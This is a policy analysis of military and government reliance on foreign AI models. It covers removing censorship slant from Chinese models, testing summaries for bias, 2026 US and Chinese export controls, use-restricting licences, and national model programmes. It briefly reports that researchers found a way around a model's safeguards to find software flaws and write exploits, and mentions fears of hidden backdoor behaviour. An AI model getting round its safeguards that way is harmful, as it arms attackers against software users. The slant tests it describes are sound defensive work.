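Refusals are the easiest part of a model's slant to remove. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had post-trained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Perplexity reported that the model answered them and was as good as the original at mathematics and reasoning. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes another approach, in which engineers find the weights most closely associated with censorship and edit or remove them. The resulting models also answered sensitive questions and kept most of their other abilities.

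The findings of Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara suggest why retraining works. If a fact appears in a model's reasoning but not in its answer, retraining doesn't have to teach the model that fact, only change what it includes in its answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* concludes that R1's censorship is not permanent, but that it is also not a separate layer that can be removed to reveal a neutral model.

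Slant from pretraining may be harder to correct because it involves no refusals that further training could remove. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an American model with little Chinese text in its training, and continued its pretraining on news articles scripted by the Chinese state. They then gave it standard post-training in English. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80 percent of the time. After 64,000, its answers described China as a democracy, whereas the original's had described it as an autocracy.

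Ordinary post-training can leave this sort of slant in place. The researchers used a small model and were not trying to remove the slant, so targeted retraining might still work. The experiment suggests that a ministry should retrain in every language its analysts use, because a few thousand English examples might leave a model's account of events in Chinese largely unchanged.

Distillation gave a more encouraging result. The American company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash to test whether censorship would carry over, even through answers on unrelated subjects. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that it did not. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model said there was no evidence that they existed, while the new model said the evidence showed that they did. CTGT used 152 pairs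 of questions, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention China.

CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. It designed the new model for financial calculations, so the training material may have contained few political answers. A developer who trained a model on thousands of summaries of world events written by a Chinese model might get a different result.

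Whoever retrains a model also has to check for slant on subjects they did not target. Engineers who retrain a model on Tiananmen and Xinjiang may never ask it about ethnic minorities in Mongolia, yet CEIAS found that such questions also prompted official Chinese language. CEIAS tested the developers' own versions, so its results do not show how many of these responses would survive in a retrained model like R1-1776. Its method would suit a ministry well, because the questions are easy to write and testers can ask them before and after retraining. CSIS likewise recommends that governments fine-tune models on material chosen by their own experts and keep testing them, although its benchmarks have not measured how well the fine-tuning works.

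### A Taiwan Strait incident

The following example is invented. A Taiwanese patrol boat reports that a Chinese coastguard ship crossed the median line, the unofficial boundary down the middle of the Taiwan Strait, at 06:10. Radar confirms the crossing. At 06:40 the Chinese ship fires a water cannon at the patrol boat and injures two sailors. Beijing calls the voyage a routine patrol and accuses the Taiwanese crew of a dangerous approach. An analyst gives all this to an unmodified Chinese model and asks for a short summary.

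The model writes that a coastguard ship on routine patrol near "China's Taiwan region" took measures after another vessel approached it dangerously. The summary omits the crossing and the injuries. The analyst recognises the official phrase and discards the summary.

The ministry then post-trains the model on several thousand summaries written by its own staff. The new summary uses neutral names, gives both times and reports the injuries. But it opens with Beijing's statement and uses the word "claims" for Taiwan's report that the ship crossed the line, although the radar track is in the file. This summary is much better than the first, so its remaining slant is more likely to reach a commander uncorrected.

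To find the remaining slant, a tester could swap the two sides' names and leave every other fact unchanged. If the model now opens with the injuries and states the crossing as a fact, its wording depended on who was responsible. One pair of summaries would prove little, because models often answer the same question differently each time. The tester would need many incidents, several runs of each, and source reports in both Chinese and English. The ministry could then add the failures to its training examples and repeat the test with new incidents.

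### Whether a national model would be free of slant

A country that pretrains its own model avoids the duties that Chinese law places on Chinese developers, but it still has to train on web text. If its own language has too little text, it will need to use a good deal of English or Chinese, and its model will pick up some of the same slant that Waight and colleagues found in American models.

The team could at least search its own data for passages that match known state media, as Waight and colleagues did with CulturaX, and remove them before training. This would catch copied text more reliably than new text that repeats the same claims. A team that distilled a foreign model to save money would have less to search, because the foreign developer would still hold the original training data.

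National developers can also steer a model towards local values. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, differed from the other models in Buyl and colleagues' study when it answered in French and Spanish. Buyl and colleagues suggest that their results may lead governments to support domestic models, particularly for languages with little training text. That is a reasonable cultural aim, but a model that reflects local values may still describe a foreign crisis inaccurately.

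A home government may add its own slant, sometimes without intervening in the model's development. Waight and colleagues examined 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of a language's speakers. Where the press was less free, American models tended to describe the country's government more favourably in that language than in English. A national model trained mostly on text in that language could absorb the same pro-government slant. Governments can also demand a slant openly, as Russia does with its test for traditional values, and private developers can introduce one. Waight and colleagues note that xAI acknowledged that a change to its Grok chatbot had steered it towards a particular political topic.

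An intelligence service may find slant towards its own country the hardest to notice. French analysts would distrust a summary that repeated Beijing's language, but might accept one that repeated their own government's assumptions about a rival. A ministry with a national model would therefore need the same tests as one with a foreign model, including some in which its own country is at fault.

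## Whether a supplier can cut off or restrict a model

Even if a ministry is satisfied that a foreign model has no backdoor and little slant, a decision made abroad could still limit its use of the model. Such a decision can take four forms, which have very different effects on a copy stored on the ministry's own disks.

A developer or its government can end a hosted service, which immediately cuts off everyone who uses the model over the internet, but downloaded copies keep working. A developer can also publish weights under a licence that forbids military use. An army can still run the model, but it breaks the licence by doing so. A developer can keep its next model private, by choice or on its government's orders, so that the version a ministry already has falls further behind each month. A third country's government can also forbid the use of a model. The weights still work, but companies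 that host them or build on them can face penalties.

### The export order of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered the company's Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. Late that evening it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

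According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, another American company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The workaround let users do things such as find unknown software flaws and write working exploits for them. The order made no exception for allied governments, though they had done nothing to prompt it. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, an essay on American policy, says that the UK AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the models, was reportedly among those that lost access.

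Commerce based the order on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person. The department also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

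Access returned in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not address Fable 5. Anthropic described the organisations approved to use Mythos 5 as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. According to a Lawfare analysis published in October, both models returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the withdrawal. The analysis calls the arrangement that has since emerged a de facto licensing system. American organisations regained access first, which may matter to an allied ministry as much as the length of the interruption.

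According to the essay on American policy, allies' concern was clear at that month's G7 meeting. Four days after the withdrawal, Lecornu warned about partners who could turn off France's AI. In August, Ha Jung-woo warned in South Korea about the return of export controls.

American officials had been giving partners a different message. In February Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told governments in New Delhi that they could have sovereign AI by adopting American technology while their own companies caught up. On 23 June, with both models still offline, Jacob Helberg of the State Department called digital sovereignty a trap that would leave countries with small-scale copies of last year's breakthroughs. The essay points out that neither official said what assurance partners had that the United States would not withdraw the technology. It recommends giving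 them one, but accepts that Washington should not bind itself to supply a country that becomes an adversary. Washington would presumably decide when that exception applied, so the assurance might not do much to reassure a worried ally.

Woodward and Rogoyski treat the order as proof that a producer state can withdraw its best models within days, even from allies. Downloaded weights kept working, but a ministry relying on them would not have had a model as capable as Mythos even before the order.

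### China's draft export catalogue

China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their export catalogue on 16 October 2026. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) summarises the official text, which would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26. Chinese state media outlet Global Times reports in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the banned group includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work. The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities.

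The rules for ordinary models matter more to a foreign ministry than the prohibitions, because it could never have downloaded most of the prohibited technology. According to comments from China's commerce ministry reported in Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, deploying a large Chinese model on local servers abroad can count as a restricted export if it transfers listed technology. The controls don't cover using the same model through an app, a website or a programming interface, or running a lightweight model on a device. A Chinese company that hosts its model in its own cloud overseas could get easier treatment.

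This is nearly the reverse of the American order, which treated access over the internet as the export. A cautious defence ministry would also want the reverse. It could freely use a Chinese company's online service, which would receive its questions and documents, but Beijing would have a say over the private copy on a closed network.

The draft controls exclude technology already in the public domain through open-source releases, including published model weights, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting. It is less clear how the controls would apply to a new model, because its weights are not public until the developer publishes them. Yicai Global reports that open-source exports could qualify for automatic licensing, which suggests that officials may treat the first publication of a controlled model as an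 export they would normally expect to approve.

Since 16 October, exporters have had to register overseas transfers and licences of the listed technologies, including transfers already under way. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download by the same day. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the registration duty lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect. The draft did not stop these releases, but it gives officials advance notice of new models and a point at which they could refuse a release.

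*Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, recounts a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release. In a speech in Shanghai nine days after that report, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source and called for laws and early warning systems to keep AI secure. The commentary argues that openness and security will be harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier, because nobody can control a model's dangerous abilities once its weights are public.

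Predictions that Beijing would close its models have been wrong so far. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) noted in August that observers had been making them since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, yet open releases had continued. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an analysis of what the October draft could mean for AI sovereignty, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw signs of a potential shift. The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the supply but was not doing so. The November release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is consistent with that view.

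A halt to new open-weight releases would affect many countries that describe their models as national. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by a co-author of a CNAS index, counts 50 government-backed language model projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclose how they build their models, 17 train from scratch, 19 start from existing open weights and four do both. That means 23 of the 40 rely on others' weights for at least some of their work. These projects could keep the models they have, but might need a new base for the next generation.

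Dependence can also spread from the weights to the technology around them. Lawfare compares free Chinese weights with the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to foreign telephone networks. Ethiopia came to depend on its network, and it needed years and a rival supplier, also Chinese, to regain some bargaining power. A ministry can avoid some of this dependence by running Chinese weights on hardware and software from elsewhere. If it also bought Chinese servers, support and development tools, switching models would cost more.

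### American proposals to restrict Chinese weights

A third government can also interfere, as the US government considered doing after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. American officials accused Moonshot of illegally distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. Just Security calls the allegation technically weak and quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought that, given the timing, Fable 5 had probably contributed nothing to K3. Officials suggested several restrictions, including what Just Security calls the "puzzling idea" of applying export controls to imports, meaning foreign models that American companies buy or use.

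None of these proposals is known to have become a rule, although the United States already bars Chinese AI from its own defence systems.

A wider ban could not delete Kimi from a European ministry's servers, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. American hosting companies are one plausible chokepoint, because the US government can reach their offices and bank accounts. Defence contractors are another, because a European firm that also sold to the Pentagon might refuse to work on a system containing Kimi, even if the ministry and Moonshot had no objection.

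The United States has used its export rules to try to influence foreign users of Chinese AI hardware. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaching those rules, saying that Huawei had probably designed or made the chips with American technology. A similar claim about Chinese model weights would be harder to enforce, because a ministry can copy a file without a traceable shipment.

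### Licences that forbid military use

Meta gives away the weights of its Llama models but attaches conditions to their use. Its use policy prohibits military, warfare and espionage applications. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. In November 2024 Meta kept the general prohibition but announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and it extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meta did not add France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and NATO and EU institutions until September 2025, so the French army had to wait ten months longer than the British army for Meta's permission.

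The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which AI developers have borrowed from ordinary software, do not prohibit military use. Apache 2.0 grants perpetual and irrevocable rights, although users who bring a patent suit over the work lose their patent rights under the licence. The MIT licence grants permission "without restriction" but does not include the word "irrevocable". Alibaba released Qwen 3 under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek released R1 under MIT. Under these licences, a European army is freer to use the two Chinese models than to use Llama.

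A developer can change its terms with each release. DeepSeek's earlier models came with a licence that prohibited military use "in any way", and the company could return to such terms for a future model. Some developers have reserved broader powers. Google's terms for Gemma 2, the base of Bulgaria's BgGPT, gave it the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believed a user had broken the terms. Google has no technical means of restricting a copy on a closed network, but a ministry's lawyers would still have to consider the clause.

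Licences have done little to stop a foreign military from using open models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta said this use was unauthorised but had no way to take the model back. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, had already warned that countries of concern could use open models in military planning and operations, whatever the licence.

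A developer would also struggle to enforce its terms in court. It would seldom know what was running on a closed military network. American law allows some suits against foreign states over their commercial dealings but protects their military property from seizure. Whether copyright covers weights is also unsettled, because a training program sets them automatically.

A friendly defense ministry has more reason than a hostile one to comply with a license that prohibits military use. Its lawyers would probably advise against a deliberate breach, and a contractor that fine-tuned the model might have American customers or assets that a court could reach. The prohibition therefore mainly restricts armed forces that want to obey it. They can avoid it by choosing weights licensed under Apache 2.0 or MIT, which costs much less than training a model.

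### A domestic company that refuses

Licence terms can also put a company in conflict with its own country's military. Froman's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* describes the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in late February 2026. Anthropic's Claude was the first major language model on classified American networks, and the armed forces and intelligence agencies already used it extensively. The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday to allow Claude to be used for "all lawful purposes".

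Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance, because the law had not caught up with what AI could infer about a person's life, or for fully autonomous weapons, because it did not think the models were reliable enough to operate without human involvement. The Pentagon threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would let the government effectively commandeer Claude, or to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which might stop the Pentagon and its major contractors from using the company's products at all. Until then, the government had reserved that label for adversaries of the United States. Anthropic held its position, and the Pentagon later applied the label.

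Claude was an American model by any test of origin, yet the American armed forces could not use it as they wished. A rule like South Korea's, which is based on who designed and pretrained a model, would not prevent the same dispute. A government that wants unrestricted use has to secure it separately, either by obtaining a copy of the weights under a contract without use restrictions or by owning the laboratory. A foreign open-weight model under Apache 2.0 would give an army more freedom than a domestic model it could use only on the company's terms.

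A government has more ways to put pressure on a developer based in its own country. Because Anthropic is an American company, Washington could threaten to commandeer Claude in a way that a European government could not. In June, the United States used another of these powers to stop Anthropic from serving foreigners. An ally that relies on Anthropic's hosted models therefore has to worry about both the company's rules and the American government's.

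Froman also asks whether citizens remain sovereign if their government can use such models without limits. Some people would see a company's ability to refuse as a safeguard, which a state laboratory under military control would remove.

### GPS and Galileo

Supporters of national models can cite Galileo, the satellite navigation system that American allies in Europe developed partly because the United States might deny them GPS. The American military runs GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres. The United States had never cut Europe off, and the Pentagon lobbied against Galileo, but European governments approved its development in 2002. They also hoped it would benefit European industry.

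The GPS precedent supports duplicating a service more than duplicating a file. A GPS receiver needs a fresh signal every time it calculates a position, so the operator can degrade the service at any moment. Anthropic's hosted models are similar. Downloaded weights are more like a printed map, which the publisher cannot take back but may decline to update.

Galileo also shows how long it can take to duplicate a system. It began initial services in December 2016, more than fourteen years after the decision to develop it, and cost billions of euros. The delay was tolerable because a position accurate to a few metres was still useful in 2016, but an AI programme that reached 2026 performance in 2040 would be of little use.

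European countries built Galileo together, and most modern receivers use it alongside GPS. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, users fell back on the American signal. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a joint European model that governments kept alongside American and Chinese ones. Suppliers would still have some leverage under that arrangement. Britain helped build Galileo, but after it voted to leave the EU, the EU excluded it from the secure signal reserved for member governments. Britain then studied building its own satellite system and abandoned the plan in 2020.

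### How quickly a frozen copy loses value

If every foreign supplier stopped publishing weights, a ministry would still have the last model it downloaded. If that model can summarize a supply report today, it can do so in five years. Its training data will not cover new commanders, equipment or place names, but staff can include this information in the documents they give it or fine-tune the model on it. For such work, the ministry would mainly lose the better performance of a newer model.

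A frozen copy loses value faster in tasks where the ministry has an opponent. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which tested the best public models on a realistic simulated attack on a company network. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model from eighteen months earlier, so a ministry with a copy frozen in 2024 would have had about a sixth of the newer model's ability. A full attempt with the newer model cost only about £65. A defender does not necessarily need a model as strong as the attacker's, because attacks by current models are fairly easy to detect and mostly exploit known weaknesses. But a defender who needs to find flaws before an attacker does has reason to worry about an eighteen-month delay.

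The ministry would do better to keep its frozen foreign copy until pretraining produces a better national model. If the copy was *G* months behind the leading models at the cut-off, and a national programme stays *L* months behind them as they advance, the programme will match the copy *L* − *G* months after the cut-off. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind, so a national programme two years behind would need about 21 months to match a frozen copy of it, and one a year behind would need about nine.

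If only China stopped releasing models and American releases kept their pace, a ministry could replace its frozen Chinese model with an equally capable American one after about three months, the current gap between the two countries' best open weights. All but the strongest national programmes would take much longer to produce a replacement.

Pretraining its own model makes most sense for a state that could stay within about a year of the leaders and wants insurance against losing both American and Chinese models for several years. The state would have to start before the cut-off, because its team would need time to learn and the suppliers that withheld models might also withhold chips. A state that could not keep up might do better to store several permissively licensed models and buy enough hardware to run them.

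## What governments and armed forces have done

States that distrust a supplier's models have responded in four main ways. They have banned a rival's models, adapted foreign weights, bought models from a company at home or in an allied country, or paid for a model trained from scratch. Most have done more than one, and many of the programmes do not serve the armed forces.

| Country | What it has done | Main public reason | Known use |
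|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Removes DeepSeek from defence systems; buys from American companies | Chinese influence and dependence on China | Military |
| China | Experimented with Llama; now buys Chinese models and trains small ones on American models' answers | Self-reliance and protection of classified data | Military |
| France | Buys from Mistral | Control over data and systems | Military |
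| United Kingdom | Pays for software that can swap one model for another | Adaptability and autonomy | Military |
| Ukraine | Adapts Google's Gemma | Language and control over data | Mainly civilian |
| Russia | Has some models trained from scratch and others started from Qwen | Sovereignty and national values | Civilian; military use undisclosed |
| South Korea | Funds models trained from scratch | Industry, language and fear of losing access | Civilian, though companies are courting the armed forces |

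South Korea's programme comes closest to what supporters of national pretraining recommend, but it is civilian. The American and Chinese armed forces have stated their distrust of foreign models most openly, and they mostly buy from domestic companies that were already training models to sell to other customers.

### The American defence ban

Section 1532 of the American defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, has a compulsory part and an optional one. The AGORA database of AI laws reproduces the text in its entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The compulsory part names DeepSeek and High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek. It gave the Pentagon 30 days to order the removal of their AI from its systems and devices, and it forbids contractors to use that AI on defence contracts. The ban also covers AI from any entity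 that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20 percent stake.

For other companies, the Secretary of Defense only has to consider issuing a similar exclusion. A company is eligible for exclusion if it meets any one of three tests:

- It appears on the government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several lists of restricted foreign parties, or on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.
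- It has its legal home in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- One of those countries has ownership, control or influence over it that no security arrangement has mitigated.

The Secretary must also find a risk to national security. If the Secretary then issues the guidance, contractors have to follow it too.

The developers of the leading Chinese models all appear to meet at least one test. Moonshot is a Beijing company. Z.ai, or Zhipu, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which is part of the screening list. Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which grew to 188 firms in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Alibaba denied military ties and threatened to sue. The Secretary could therefore exclude their models, Kimi, GLM and Qwen, but section 1532 does not itself exclude them. The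 June listing also stops the Pentagon from contracting directly with Alibaba, but an engineer can download Qwen without buying anything from the company.

This section is the strictest American rule on Chinese models, but it lets the Secretary waive either ban case by case. The permitted grounds are scientific research; evaluation, training, testing or other analysis for national security; counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other operational military activities; and "mission critical functions". The last two grounds are broad enough to cover operational use as well as laboratory tests. The Secretary must take the steps he or she considers necessary to reduce the risks, but the section sets no minimum and does not require a report to Congress.

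### Models built on DeepSeek's weights

Section 1532's ban covers AI "or successor artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek, which leaves unclear whether it applies to a model that another company has built on DeepSeek's weights. Perplexity's R1-1776, for example, is a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. A contractor could argue that Perplexity developed R1-1776 and that "successor" refers to DeepSeek's own later releases. A Pentagon lawyer could reply that the contractor is still running DeepSeek's weights with modest changes. A cautious contractor would avoid the model, since it could lose the contract if it made a mistake.

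A test based on the developer can also exclude a model with American pretraining. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several smaller models made by training Llama and Qwen on R1's answers. DeepSeek developed the Llama version in the ordinary sense of the word, so the Pentagon has to remove it even though Meta did the pretraining. If an American company had trained Llama on the same answers, the Pentagon would have much less reason under the text to remove that model.

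The rule for civilian agencies is broader. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told them to remove DeepSeek's products and third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). That wording covers R1-1776 far more clearly than section 1532 does. Read literally, it might also cover a program someone wrote with DeepSeek's help.

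Either rule is hard to enforce if nobody knows which models a product contains. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committees took evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. A defence contractor might not know that its programmers use a coding tool built on a Chinese model, and so might not remove it.

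The committees' seven-month investigation also gives the clearest public account of why American lawmakers distrust these models. Lawmakers fear hidden behaviour, and the committees warn that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Lawmakers also fear dependence, and the committees compare Chinese AI with the network equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold cheaply to American carriers. The House intelligence committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

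A third reason is what other people can do with the models. An American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees also describe attacks on South Korean banks in which the intruder reportedly used a tool running on a DeepSeek model. Removing Chinese models from Pentagon computers does not prevent such attacks, and it may deny American defenders a useful model unless they get a waiver to test it.

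The committees' first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The committees see the lack of a competitively priced American open-weight model as a main cause of the problem and want American developers to supply one. This is the trusted-supplier argument, which leaves pretraining to companies.

### A domestic supplier the Pentagon distrusts

The American armed forces already rely on American companies for their most capable models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In 2026, after a dispute over military uses of Claude, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government more often applies to companies it suspects of ties to adversarial governments. Croxton (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain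 risk'*, that Anthropic had lost its court challenge to the label.

The Pentagon has acted formally against both DeepSeek, because it fears Chinese influence over the company, and the American developer Anthropic, because the two disagreed over permitted uses of Anthropic's models. Pretraining those models in the United States did not resolve that disagreement. Neither case is known to have led the Pentagon to pretrain a large general-purpose model of its own, and it has had little need to, since several other American suppliers are available.

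### China's armed forces

China now has strong models of its own, but its military researchers, like many of its companies, began with American ones. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama and its architecture. DeepSeek released R1, which did not depend on an American base model, a little more than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Before then, researchers linked to the Chinese army had fine-tuned an early Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, an intelligence tool that became public in 2024.

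These researchers used an American model even though they had as much reason as anyone to distrust it. But they were experimenting, and no public evidence shows that the army put ChatBIT into service. Recorded Future (2025), a company that analyses security threats, judged that the Chinese military and defence industry had very likely adapted both foreign and domestic models for intelligence work.

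Chinese military tenders from 2025 refer mostly to domestic models. A Reuters report in BusinessWorld found DeepSeek in a dozen tenders that year and Alibaba's Qwen in one. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also lists iFlytek, a Chinese company known for speech recognition, as a supplier, and describes the military as adopting commercially available models.

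According to Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the House committees' report cites an earlier notice, from October 2024, for Zhipu's GLM models to run on a military office network, where staff could adapt them for local use. In January 2026 the military sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. A notice of 10 July 2026 specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed environment where personnel practise attacking and defending computers.

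Cheung and Lau find that self-reliance is a strong motive for the Chinese army to buy DeepSeek. Chinese military writers praise the model as a gain in technological sovereignty because it can run on Huawei's Ascend chips, which are less advanced than the best American ones. One of the largest contractors, 100 Trust, advertises that its core components are made in China. But a private company trained DeepSeek and released it publicly before the army adopted it, so the army's motive does not explain why the model exists. Many of the models in the tenders, including DeepSeek's, were also trained on American-designed chips.

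Some in the Chinese military distrust even AI models trained in China. Cheung and Lau describe analysts who worry that because parts of the DeepSeek ecosystem are open source, outsiders could manipulate the models or extract data from them. Others report that the smaller V3 model sometimes gives unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Supporters of wide deployment answer with more safeguards, including shared verification and watermarks for tracing a model. A Western ministry might take much the same precautions with a foreign model.

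### Training on American models' answers

Chinese military researchers also use American models without running their weights. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found widespread use of distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. AsiaOne published the Reuters report as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, supplied some of the material.

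Researchers in Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, wanted help with sensitive source code but considered third-party models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on those summaries for use entirely inside military networks. Reuters does not explain how the unit decided which code it could safely send to an American company.

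The unit's distrust was mainly about where its data would go. It was willing to train a Chinese model on an American model's answers, although the Chinese model could have picked up errors or slant from them. Anyone who insists that training data come from a trusted source would object, as would anyone who feared that OpenAI might recognise the user and alter the answers. The unit apparently judged these dangers smaller than the benefit, at least for summaries that its engineers could compare with the original code.

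Other examples in the review are weaker evidence about trust in foreign models. At the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a program that monitors and moderates social media. The National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that drones could analyse video after losing their communications. The Academy of Military Sciences did something similar to recognise targets at sea. AsiaOne does not report that an American model was the teacher in either of the last two cases.

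Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who analysed over 60 of the papers, sees a systematic effort to capture the reasoning steps of Western models and transfer them to smaller systems that the military can control. This costs less than pretraining a leading model. It also makes models harder to sort by nationality, because a model trained this way has Chinese weights and a Chinese developer but learned partly from an American model's output.

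### France and Britain

France has a domestic company that pretrains large language models, so its armed forces can use a French model without training one themselves. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement giving its forces and several related public bodies access to Mistral's models and services. The ministry's own AI agency oversees the agreement, and the models are to run on French infrastructure. The stated aim is to keep control of data and technology, which fits the position on sovereignty in defence AI that the ministry published in June.

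Mistral had been training and selling models since 2023, with money from both American and European investors. The ministry's distrust of foreign suppliers gave it a reason to choose Mistral, but did not create the company. France would be better evidence for the pretraining argument if Mistral had closed or fallen far behind and the ministry had then paid to train a replacement in France.

On 2 December 2026 the British government announced a £3.1 million contract with Arondite, a British defence technology company. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) says the contract will let defence swap AI models from a wide range of suppliers in and out without replacing the underlying systems. The contract extends Cobalt, a platform that the Royal Navy, the UK Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use. The government's stated aims are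 adaptability and "strategic autonomy", and Arondite will do all the development in Britain.

The announcement often uses the word "sovereign", but the sovereign part is the connecting software. The UK government's *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, which described the same kind of work earlier, also asked firms to connect data and leading AI capabilities securely across defence systems. Neither document names the models or says whether Chinese ones would be acceptable.

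Woodward and Rogoyski recommend this approach. It has the same weakness against hidden behaviour, because somebody has to notice the behaviour before deciding to switch models. Each new model also needs its own tests, so the time needed to switch depends on testing as well as software.

A second contract in the same programme pays Doubleword, another British company, £2 million over 18 months to give government access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure. Doubleword's task is to halve the cost per unit of output. The announcement presents this contract as serving government generally. Together the two contracts spend £5.1 million on running and swapping models that others have trained.

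Britain may still get a model of its own from the private sector. City AM's *Britain's first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing* reports that the startup Cosine plans to train a model, Lumen Sovereign, entirely on British infrastructure. The defence company BAE Systems has joined the plan, alongside BT and several banks. BAE's involvement suggests a possible military market, but most of the named backers are civilian, and the plan does not commit the Ministry of Defence to using the model.

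### Ukraine and Russia

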